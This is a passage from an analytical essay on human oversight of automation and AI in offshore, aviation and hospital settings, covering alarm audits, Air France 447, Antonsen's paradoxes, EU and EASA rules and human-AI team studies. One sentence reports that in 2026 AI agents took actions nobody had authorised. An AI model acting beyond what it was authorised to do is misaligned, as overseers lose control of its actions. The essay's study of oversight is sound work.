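- whether operators could make sense of the automation
- whether operators had the right skills and training

The best figures come from a separate series of 54 audits of control-room alarm systems, in which more than 60% of the companies had not analysed their operators' total workload, including mental workload. Johnsen and Park add that only one installation in the regulator's 2021–2022 alarm audit received no remarks. These results are troubling because the industry has known about alarm overload since at least the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. However, audits check for rule breaches and cannot show how often a breach leads to an accident.

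Crews on the supply ship *Sjøborg* and the cruise ship *Viking Sky* did not understand or resolve several alarms, and automatic systems then cut power or propulsion at a dangerous moment. Protective equipment had a similar effect in the Iberian blackout.

In 2020, an incident with the blowout preventer on the rig *Rowan Stavanger* caused only some mechanical damage. Johnsen and colleagues list many contributing factors from the regulator's investigation, including the design of a locking mechanism, training, workload, unclear roles and cost pressure in the contract. A finding of "operator error" alone would have left out most of these. The regulator has found that companies' own investigations are weak at explaining why people acted as they did. In 2022 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF wrote guidelines for the regulator on examining human factors after an accident.

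Investigators can also blame design too much. Johnsen and Park rightly reject the common claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents, which has no scientific basis. But they mention a discussion in which one of them and the design expert Don Norman started by assuming that poor design causes 80% of all accidents. The studies they cite support a figure of 40–50%, and Johnsen and Park warn that even this depends on accident investigations of uneven quality.

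### Machine learning as a safety barrier

Many floating rigs use computer-controlled thrusters to stay above the well. In a drive-off, the thrusters wrongly push the rig off position, and the crew may have to disconnect from the well quickly. Nicola Paltrinieri and two colleagues tested a deep neural network on such a scenario in 2019. They found its predictions reasonably accurate, but warned that the model had built-in limitations and that people had to choose and adapt it carefully. In a later chapter of Le Coze and Antonsen's book, Paltrinieri asked whether industry was moving towards "no-brainer" safety management, and concluded that industry was not even close to it. Even when a machine predicts rare accidents, uncertainty remains in the choices people make when they build the model.

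Accuracy can be a misleading measure for rare events. If a drive-off begins in one hour out of 10,000, a model that always predicts "no drive-off" is right 99.99% of the time and has no value. Testing the model only on real drive-offs would be better, but there may be few of them. A model that in truth detects only 55% of drive-offs would still detect five out of five about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

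Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe the same shortage of data. Companies have many recordings of normal operation but few of accidents, so a model learns little about the situations where people need it most. The three work for Equinor and propose a framework for including AI in the methods the company already uses to prevent major accidents.

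Those methods rely on safety barriers, which are equipment or human tasks that prevent an accident or limit the damage. The framework distinguishes three roles for AI:

| Role of the AI | Example | Possible failure on a rig |
|---|---|---|
| It is a technical barrier | It shuts down equipment | It fails to act, or acts needlessly |
| It affects a technical barrier | It looks for signs that a barrier is deteriorating | Staff postpone the repair of a valve that it wrongly rates as sound |
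| It affects a person's safety task | It diagnoses a fault during a flood of alarms | The operator follows a wrong diagnosis |

Ringstad and colleagues then look for three kinds of weakness. The model may become less accurate as conditions drift from its training data. People may rely on it too much, or distrust it and ignore it. The organisation may leave roles unclear, let skills decline, or fail to budget for maintaining the model.

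This approach has a clear advantage over testing a model by itself because it starts from a particular installation and accident. Ringstad and colleagues also doubt that human oversight is always possible, and criticise other approaches for treating the operator as the ultimate barrier. The other roles in the table deserve as much attention as the first, which may look the most dangerous. An "advisory" model that influences both the maintenance of a valve and the driller's diagnosis could weaken, at the same time, two barriers that the company counts as independent.

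The framework is still conceptual. Ringstad and colleagues say that practical tools have yet to be developed, and they report no trial on a rig. They require a controlled introduction and checks throughout a model's life, but do not say what else to do about a model that keeps learning after approval.

### How much time does a person need?

Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as people's ability, within human limits, to control a system of humans, technology and organisation so as to avoid accidents. They think this concept is more useful than the "human oversight" that the EU's AI Act requires. Under their definition, a company must provide suitable design, staffing and training as well as an operator.

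They observe that in a crisis it can take 10 minutes for a person to observe, understand and act correctly. The figure comes mainly from an industrial guideline on alarms, EEMUA 191, under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour:

60 ÷ 6 = 10 minutes per alarm.

Johnsen and Park compare this with the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. The pilots took about two minutes to decide, which they regard as an exceptional minimum, given the crew's experience and the excellent cockpit. Radar aids for avoiding collisions at sea need one to three minutes just to identify a problem. Elsewhere, the paper gives ranges of 2 to 10 minutes and 3 to 10 minutes.

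None of this measures how long operators need. The alarm guideline limits workload over an hour, so an operator might handle one alarm in two minutes and spend the rest of the time on other work. The Hudson landing is a single success by an unusually able crew. The ten-minute figure is a reasonable warning to designers who expect a bored supervisor to solve an unfamiliar problem in seconds, but it would be a poor basis for a precise safety limit.

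The time also depends on how much people have decided in advance. Airline pilots can obey a TCAS order within seconds because they do not have to work out which way to go. In the same way, suppose that gas enters a well at half a cubic metre per minute and the crew can safely remove up to 4 cubic metres. They have

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 minutes

before the kick exceeds that limit. A crew that needed ten minutes to agree on an explanation would be too late. A driller who closes the well first and asks for explanations afterwards can act in time, and the specialists then have longer to think.

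Researchers on remotely operated ships make the same demand for time. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, a 2026 article based on a book chapter Johnsen co-wrote, sets almost the same conditions for control as the NATO working group did. It argues that without these conditions, an emergency button gives only the appearance of control. The article relies on Bainbridge's argument and the Hudson landing and reports no trial with remote operators, so it extends the claim to ships without adding much evidence.

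### Checking a control room with CRIOP

Companies can check for these conditions with CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), a method that SINTEF and the oil industry have developed since the 1980s. A group of operators, designers and managers first agrees on which control room and connected systems to examine. They then go through checklists, which cover work as imagined, and discuss scenarios, which are meant to reveal work as done. The workshop takes two to five days, and the whole analysis usually takes 10 to 30 working days.

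The full checklists are long, so Johnsen and colleagues select ten main points. The group checks whether the project's scope includes people and organisation as well as technology, whether someone has analysed the safety-critical tasks, and whether operators can understand the situation at a glance. Other points concern alarms, responsibilities, testing with users and training for unwanted incidents.

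For the well in the earlier example, the checklist might confirm that the driller's display shows the tank levels. With a scenario, the group would go further, working through the minutes after the pumps stopped and asking who knew about the mud transfer, how that person would tell the driller, and what would happen if the link to shore failed. They might conclude that the system should record every transfer next to the tank level.

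Johnsen and colleagues recommend starting early, because late changes cost more. In their illustration, a change that costs $10 to $100 during the first analysis could cost $10,000 to $100,000 once the control room is in operation. But nobody has worked in a new control room yet, so a scenario at that stage relies on what experienced operators expect. Even in an existing control room, people may describe what they think they would do, so watching them at work or in a simulator, which Johnsen and colleagues also advise, is a better check.

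The main evidence for involving workers in this way comes from Norwegian supply ships. After collisions and injuries rose and one person died in 2000, crews, managers and regulators worked together on improvements, partly through a "Captains' Forum". Collisions and injuries then fell markedly. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since the effort began after an unusually bad period and there was no similar fleet without a forum to compare against.

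Companies have used the 2025 version of CRIOP on a remotely operated gas platform, Neptun Deep, and on an autonomous ferry in Stockholm. Johnsen and colleagues suggest using large language models to choose relevant questions and generate scenarios, and say that this improved efficiency and quality in pilot tests. They insist that people review the models' output. Reviewers can easily spot an irrelevant question, but they will notice a missing one only if they compare the model's selection with the full checklist.

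## Stian Antonsen on learning algorithms in safety-critical decisions

Stian Antonsen, the Norwegian sociologist who warned that standard software can remove flexibility offshore, has also examined algorithms that change their own rules. In 2003 he joined Studio Apertura, a research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, and he has written a book on safety culture. His short book chapter "Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) describes three paradoxes that he thinks hazardous industries must resolve before they use AI in safety-critical decisions.

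Antonsen's main accident example is a plane crash that involved no learning algorithm. He was interested in the designers' assumption that pilots could take over from a machine in a split second.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain rested. The flight computers also withdrew the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

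| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:00 | The captain, Marc Dubois, leaves the cockpit for his break |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; copilot Pierre-Cédric Bonin takes control and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot, David Robert, says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; Bonin keeps raising the nose |
| 02:11:07 | All the speed readings are correct again; the aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet and stalls |
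| 02:11:42 | Dubois returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. A later simulation showed that if Bonin had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the right but kept its height.

Several design choices made the situation harder to understand. Each pilot had a control stick on his own side of the cockpit, so Robert could not see that Bonin was pulling back. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers classified the readings behind the stall warning as invalid and silenced it. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, as if the pilots had made things worse. Dubois and Robert understood the problem only when Bonin said, "But I've been at maxi nose-up for a while," and by then the aircraft was too low to recover.

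Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, explain the crash of Flight 447 with what safety researchers call the paradox of almost totally safe systems, which resembles Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Automation and procedures keep an aircraft well inside its safe limits, so pilots get little experience of flying near those limits. Each wrong response by the pilots of Flight 447 also took the aircraft further outside the conditions its designers had imagined, which made the instruments more misleading.

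Accident figures suggest the problem is wider than one crew. Most types of aviation accident have become rarer, but accidents in which pilots lose control had not declined when Oliver and colleagues wrote. These accidents caused 43% of all deaths in commercial aviation between 2010 and 2014. In a shorter article, *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), the same researchers conclude that an industry that relies on people as the last resort must find ways to maintain their ability to handle rare events.

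Flight 447 is weaker evidence that automation eroded the pilots' skills. The BEA found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had that skill. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, object to treating the crash as a failure of the pilots' awareness. They analyse awareness as something that the crew and the aircraft's systems share. The hidden control stick and the returning stall warning support this view, although Bonin's prolonged pull on the stick is hard to explain by design alone.

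### Epistemic accidents

Antonsen borrows his central idea, the epistemic accident, from the sociologist John Downer. Such an accident reveals a false assumption in the knowledge behind a design or its tests. Downer's best-known example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and the roof tore away. The engineers had good reasons for their belief, and tests had seemed to support it.

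An industry can learn more from epistemic accidents than from Perrow's normal accidents, which will probably never happen again in the same way. An epistemic accident exposes a mistake that may affect every machine of the same design, so engineers can correct it. Antonsen concludes that aviation is safe partly because of lessons from past disasters, since no laboratory can reproduce every condition an aircraft will meet.

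Flight 447 partly fits this description, though the false assumption was about people instead of metal. The aviation industry had classified the loss of speed readings as manageable because it expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly and hold a suitable pitch and thrust. The BEA found that this expectation failed.

However, Downer's term applies to beliefs that were reasonable before the accident, and there had been plenty of warnings about this one. Air France captains alone had reported nine similar incidents on the same family of aircraft between May 2008 and March 2009, and crews had repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure. The European regulator had examined the icing problem and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Air France decided to replace them anyway, and modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. The Davis-Besse incident had given a similar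 warning before Three Mile Island.

### From fixed rules to learned ones

Antonsen's argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Hazardous industries already depend on algorithms, in the broad sense of rules for what to do in a given situation. A program that shuts down a plant is one, and so is a procedure for opening a pressurised valve in stages.
2. Every such rule rests on assumptions about the world that nobody can test completely.
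3. Machine learning adds assumptions. People choose the examples and label them, and the program then forms its own criteria for sorting new cases.
4. These assumptions are easy to miss because the results look objective.
5. Machine learning therefore replaces one form of human fallibility with another.
6. Dangerous and unusual situations also require common sense, which AI does not have.

He illustrates the added assumptions with a project from 2016 that tried to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The criminals' pictures came from the police, and the others were ordinary photographs in which people looked happy, so the program had basically learned to detect smiles.

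The same mistake could happen in a plant. Suppose a company trains a model on maintenance records to predict which pumps will fail. Technicians inspect a pump more often when they distrust it, so the model may learn to treat frequent inspections as a sign of trouble. If the company then cuts inspections to save money, the model will rate bad pumps as healthy. Nobody wrote this rule into the model, and a test on the old records would not reveal the problem.

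Antonsen is right that learning does not remove human judgement from the system. But his argument does not show whether the new errors are worse than the old ones, which depends on how often they happen and how they are distributed. Suppose that 100 platforms meet the same unusual fault, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. The chance that at least one crew goes wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

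Now suppose that all 100 platforms rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance of misreading the fault. Then there is a 99% chance that no platform goes wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is one in both cases. With separate crews, the first crew to make the mistake can warn the other 99, whereas a shared model's error may affect many platforms before anyone notices. But correcting the shared model once corrects it on every platform.

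### The intelligence paradox

Antonsen's first paradox is that intelligence requires experience, but experience of rare events is scarce, as the Equinor researchers also noted. He adds that it is especially hard to find data linking an operator's choices in an unusual situation to the circumstances that made those choices sensible.

This shortage affects people as well. Oliver and colleagues note that there is little data on how airliners behave in extreme positions, so engineers cannot build simulators that reproduce those positions accurately. Pilots trained on those simulators have the same gap in their training as a model would. A company that compares a model with an operator should therefore check which situations each has been trained on.

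The paradox also concerns the kind of intelligence the work needs. Antonsen distinguishes narrow skill at one task, physical skill such as running over rough ground, and the common sense to interpret almost any situation. He thought that AI had only narrow skill, apart from some expensive robots with physical skill, and that common-sense AI had not been invented. A model might predict rain from clouds without knowing what a cloud is, and could likewise rank the consequences of different actions without understanding what an accident is.

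His chapter appeared in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) says the release dramatically changed how people understood AI, which until then had looked like more powerful automation. By 2026, general-purpose models can discuss almost any subject, explain why one event led to another, write working software, and solve many problems that differ from those in their training. Antonsen's claim that AI handles only narrow tasks and is more or less clueless about causes is no longer true of the best systems.

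Whether such a model understands death as a person does is a philosophical question. A control room needs to know how often the model is wrong in rare and dangerous conditions, and high test scores say little about that. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without a mistake is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model would need to answer about 30,000 questions in a row correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs less than once in 10,000. A perfect score on 1,000 questions shows only that the error rate is probably below about 0.3%. These figures also assume that the questions resemble what the model will handle in service, the assumption Downer warns about.

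Kirwan notes that general-purpose models sometimes give false or bizarre answers, known as hallucinations, and he expects aviation to use mainly narrow AI until at least 2030. In 2026, agents from some laboratories also took actions that nobody had authorised and that a sensible human colleague would usually avoid.

Antonsen may also overrate common sense. He writes that people can make good guesses in rare situations from incomplete information, as the pilots did in the Hudson landing. Yet in his main case, three qualified pilots spent most of four minutes unable to work out what was happening. They would have done better with a simple rule, such as holding the pitch and thrust steady until the speed readings returned.

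The claim about common sense supports only this part of his argument. The other two paradoxes, about checking a machine and approving it, would remain even if the machine had excellent common sense.

### The transparency paradox

High-reliability organisations double-check important decisions. Antonsen argues that a learning algorithm becomes an actor in safety management, so its decisions should be double-checked too. But if nobody can examine how the algorithm interprets a situation, an organisation that relies on it breaks its own principles of redundancy and accountability.

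Marsden and Steyer (2025) share the concern. In *AI and safety management*, they describe the opacity of deep-learning models as structural, meaning it comes from how the models work. A large neural network spreads its "rule" over millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can read it the way they can read a fixed pressure limit.

One reply is that people are opaque too. An airline cannot look inside a pilot's head, so it relies on training, examinations and the pilot's record. The BEA's report shows how thin some of these checks were. French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which made 350,000 flights:

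350,000 ÷ 80 = 4,375 flights per inspection.

Crews also knew what the inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly. The BEA concluded that individual performance was extremely difficult to demonstrate. By comparison, engineers can run a model through millions of simulated cases, and an exact copy should perform the same way.

This reply has a weakness, because examining a person depends on what people have in common. An examiner who watches a pilot handle an engine failure can assume that the pilot also knows what a runway is. A model may pass the same test and then fail at something no examiner would think to check. Its record on past cases is therefore a less reliable guide to new ones than a pilot's, even when its record is much longer.

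How much the opacity matters also depends on what the second person checks. On a carrier deck, listeners check the setting of the arresting gear and do not need to know what the operator was thinking. An organisation can check an opaque model in the same way if it can tell independently whether the model's answer is right. The paradox is more serious when the answer is a judgement, such as whether the flow from a well is harmless. The driller then needs to compare the model's reasons with facts the model may lack, such as an unrecorded transfer of mud.

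Engineers can test the reasons a model gives for its recommendations. Suppose a model recommends replacing a valve and gives strong vibration as the reason. An engineer can substitute a normal vibration reading and run the model again. If it still recommends replacement, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This test is easier on a model than on a person, but it covers only the causes that someone thinks to vary.

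Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, add that a technically correct explanation may mean nothing to the people who must use it. A chart of the 20 inputs that most influenced a diagnosis might help a data scientist but be useless to a driller with eight minutes to control a kick. They recommend that organisations become able to explain a system's decisions to different groups, which takes trained people as well as software.

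Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, describe oversight as a step beyond transparency, because operators need the power to take control and correct the system as well as an understanding of it. They cite research on automated cars which found that drivers busy with another task often need about 27 seconds to recover before taking over. On Flight 447, the crew had less than a minute between the autopilot's disconnection and the stall. The researchers' November 2022 search found only 12 relevant articles, so their review offers little evidence about the general-purpose models that followed.

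Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue in *The Missing Variable* that existing risk evaluation methods overlook how people, technology and organisation interact when AI assists operators.

### The verification paradox

Regulators normally approve a system based on evidence of how it behaves. If the system keeps learning, that evidence describes an earlier version. Antonsen hopes regulators will never let critical decision processes change unsupervised. But he thinks they lack the rules, audit tools and expertise to supervise self-learning algorithms, and that doing so would be especially difficult under a regime of detailed technical requirements.

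The simplest solution is to freeze the model. Engineers train it, stop the learning, and submit the finished version for approval, as they did with the collision-avoidance table in ACAS X. If they train it again, the new version needs new tests. This removes the paradox in its strict form, because the system in service is the one the regulator examined.

But a frozen model becomes outdated as its surroundings change. Vatn and Myklebust write that developers could test a rule-based system with users until it was ready, whereas a learning system has no clear end point because developers keep retraining it on new data. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University similarly regards AI maintenance as a major and often overlooked risk, since someone has to keep updating the model and cleaning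 its data.

A company therefore has to choose how often to update. Suppose that each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. With monthly updates, the chance of at least one such fault in five years is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

With yearly updates it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

The yearly schedule leaves the model out of date for longer, which might cause more accidents than it prevents. Better tests would make the choice easier. If they reduced the chance of missing a fault to 0.2% per update, monthly updates would carry about an 11% risk of at least one missed fault over five years.

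Freezing a language model also fixes its behaviour less completely than freezing a table of numbers. A model whose internal numbers never change can still behave differently if it keeps notes from earlier work or draws on documents that staff edit. A regulator would have to approve rules for this stored material as well as the model, and the supplier would have to promise not to replace the model without notice.

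### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses the problem of transparency. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to learn the system's abilities and limits, detect problems, avoid relying on it too much, and change or stop its operation. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the setting.

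High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The duties for such uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers have until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

Flight 447 shows how hard Article 14 may be to satisfy. The pilots had full authority and working controls, but they did not understand the situation in the time available. The Act sets no minimum time for a person to take over, although time is one of the conditions for meaningful human control. A stop button would not have helped either, because the emergency began when the autopilot switched itself off. The Act requires that a system come to a halt in a safe state. For an airliner at cruising altitude, that may mean the automation must keep the aircraft steady until the crew is ready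 to take over.

Developers also have little guidance on how to prove that oversight works. Vatn and Myklebust say that few international standards deal with human factors in AI safety. They note that the next edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, refers to AI more clearly but still covers human factors mostly implicitly. A company might therefore meet detailed requirements for its software but offer only a general statement that an operator will supervise it.

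The Act requires a new assessment when a system that continues to learn changes substantially, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This could work for a model that adjusts an alarm threshold within a fixed range, but a developer probably could not describe in advance everything that a large neural network might learn.

### Europe's aviation regulator

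The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so decisions by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) matter more for aircraft. In guidance published in 2024, EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide work with a person. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or analyse | Highlights aircraft on a controller's screen |
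| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggests airports for an emergency landing |
| 2A | Carries out set tasks towards the person's goal | Flies a diversion that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Plans the diversion with the pilot and revises it as the weather changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies a drone that someone supervises from the ground |
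| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands an aircraft after its only pilot falls unconscious |

EASA reserves the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2. The boundary between 2A and 2B matters because at 2B the person and the system have to maintain a shared understanding of the situation and adjust their plans to each other. The crew of Flight 447 failed to do this, though all three were people who spoke the same language. A designer who claims level 2B should therefore have to show both that the pair works smoothly in normal conditions and that it can recover when the shared understanding breaks down.

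EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and only models that have finished learning before approval. *From Rigid Orderliness to Barely Controlled Chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) describes a stricter current position, in which aviation permits AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and bans machine learning during flight. These restrictions limit both the possible harm and the possible benefit, and regulators plan to allow wider use. A model that recognised blocked probes and advised the crew to hold the pitch steady might have saved Flight 447, but it would have received the same false speed readings as the pilots.

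Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, instead applies its existing rules to AI. *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, an interview about Havtil's research, reports examples of weak risk management in both the development and the use of AI systems. In May 2025 Havtil told companies that its requirements for managing risks and safety barriers apply to these systems too. It also expects companies to close the gap in competence between technology developers and safety specialists. These rules avoid the difficulty that Antonsen saw in detailed technical requirements, because a company has to show that its risks are under control whatever technology it uses. But they work only if the regulator's staff can judge the company's evidence, and Antonsen doubted that regulators had that expertise.

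## Hospital staff working with AI advice

Aviation regulators still keep learning algorithms out of most safety decisions, but hospitals already use them to judge which patients are in danger and which X-rays need a second look. Many hospitals aim to become high-reliability organisations, though most lack the safety record. In Le Coze and Antonsen's book, the human-factors researcher Mark Sujan cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England. They cause more than 700 deaths, or about one for every 340,000 errors.

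Hospitals are a good place to study how people and machines share decisions. Staff make the same kind of judgement thousands of times a year, mistakes are common enough to count, and researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without a machine, which nobody could do for reactor accidents. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has been tested in randomised trials.

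### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who helped develop resilience engineering, studied how nurses' judgement changes when an algorithm is wrong. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

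Everyone reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the AI's help took one of four forms:

- no help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they rated the emergency patients high and the others low.

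*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well the ratings separated the two groups of patients. Suppose that nurses working alone give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% closes it, so the average ratings no longer separate the groups. A loss of 120% makes the gap −0.6 points, which means the nurses worry more, on average, about the other patients than about the emergency patients.

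These figures describe the two extremes. They do not show how accurate a middling algorithm must be before it does more good than harm.

The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so each should have been able to catch the other's errors. Instead, participants followed misleading predictions in these cases and mistook emergencies for non-emergencies. This result is worse than the earlier redundancy calculation assumed, because that calculation had people following the machine in a random share of cases. The study also tests misleading predictions, which the Halden experiment with reactor crews did not, because its automation kept working.

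The annotations were meant to help people check the prediction, but adding them made no significant difference. Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Annotations without a prediction also improved performance in some cases and worsened it in others, but by less. The researchers think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, and that people could not reliably tell when it was wrong. They do not think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

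One likely reason is that a percentage is a direct answer, while annotations need interpretation. A nurse who has already seen "5% risk" may read a slightly raised heart rate as harmless.

Most participants in the experiment were students and only 12 were licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. Participants also rated their concern on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can walk to the bed, ask the patient a question or call a colleague.

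Results from a working hospital were more favourable. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that had introduced a warning model. The intervention was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or suffered a cardiac arrest. The two studies are compatible, because an average over thousands of patients can improve even if staff do badly in the few cases where the model is wrong.

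### The case for testing people and machines together

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that hospitals should test the staff and the algorithm together before approving a system. They call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020. The test has to include cases where the algorithm does well, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails, and the testers should report the results for each kind separately.

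Their objection to a single average is easy to illustrate. Suppose that an algorithm gives good advice in 95% of cases, which improves nurses' judgement by 60%, and misleading advice in the other 5%, which worsens it by 108%. (These are the midpoints of the Ohio State results.) The average change is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108 = 51.6%.

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system without knowing that, for one patient in 20, its nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a stable condition.

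Testing an algorithm alone can also overstate its benefit in practice. Sujan describes Danish software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In past calls from Copenhagen, it recognised 84% of arrests, while call handlers recognised 75%. But in a later randomised trial, handlers supported by the software did not recognise more arrests than handlers without it. The software also raised false alarms on about 3% of calls without an arrest, compared with 1% for the handlers. Handlers may therefore have learned to discount its alerts, though the trial result alone cannot show this.

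The three researchers admit that joint tests are slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data. Most of their own studies had only 20 to 30 participants. A joint test measures how much harm a wrong prediction does, but the hospital still has to find out how often the algorithm is wrong on its own patients.

They also warn against relying on patches for each failure a test uncovers, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can add new ones. They would rather help staff notice and recover from errors. One of their design principles is that a machine should let people see how its information differs from the actual situation, even when it has not detected a problem itself. For example, a warning tool could display the age of the blood test behind its prediction. A nurse who sees that the test is nine hours old has a reason to doubt a low score, even if the software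 has not flagged a problem.

### When is a pair better than its better half?

The Ohio State result raises the more general question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on this question, published between 2020 and 2023. They repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' *g*, where 0.5 means two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

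| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The first comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to give its nurses an AI adviser, and the second to one deciding whether to let either the nurses or the AI do the task alone.

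Relative skill made a large difference in the 2024 review. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs beat the better partner when that was the person (*g* = +0.46) and fell short when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54). An example shows how the second result can arise. An AI answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person overrules it 120 times, and is right on 50 of those occasions and wrong on 70. The pair then gets

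900 + 50 − 70 = 880

answers right, fewer than the AI alone, although the person caught half of its mistakes. Overruling helps only if the person is right more than half the time, which is difficult when the AI is seldom wrong.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the 2024 review found losses mainly in decisions and gains in creating content, and that experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. The larger review found a loss again, so the 2022–23 result is weak evidence that newer AI was a better partner. However, only 171 of the larger review's 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so its evidence on this point is thinner than its size suggests. AI programs searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

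Both reviews mostly cover people who had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). In the typical study, participants completed one session of about 30 trials and were never told the right answer. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, the person and machine together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

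Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. This is plausible, but none of the 74 papers deliberately varied this feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The idea also applies better to some hospital jobs than others. A nurse may learn by the end of a shift whether a patient got worse, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer.

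The 2026 review also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This too is only a correlation, but a very large Swedish trial tested one such division.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammography, and two radiologists normally read each set of images. In the MASAI trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. Examinations with a score of 10 got two readers and the rest got one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

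Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to the usual two readers. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening.

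| Result | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
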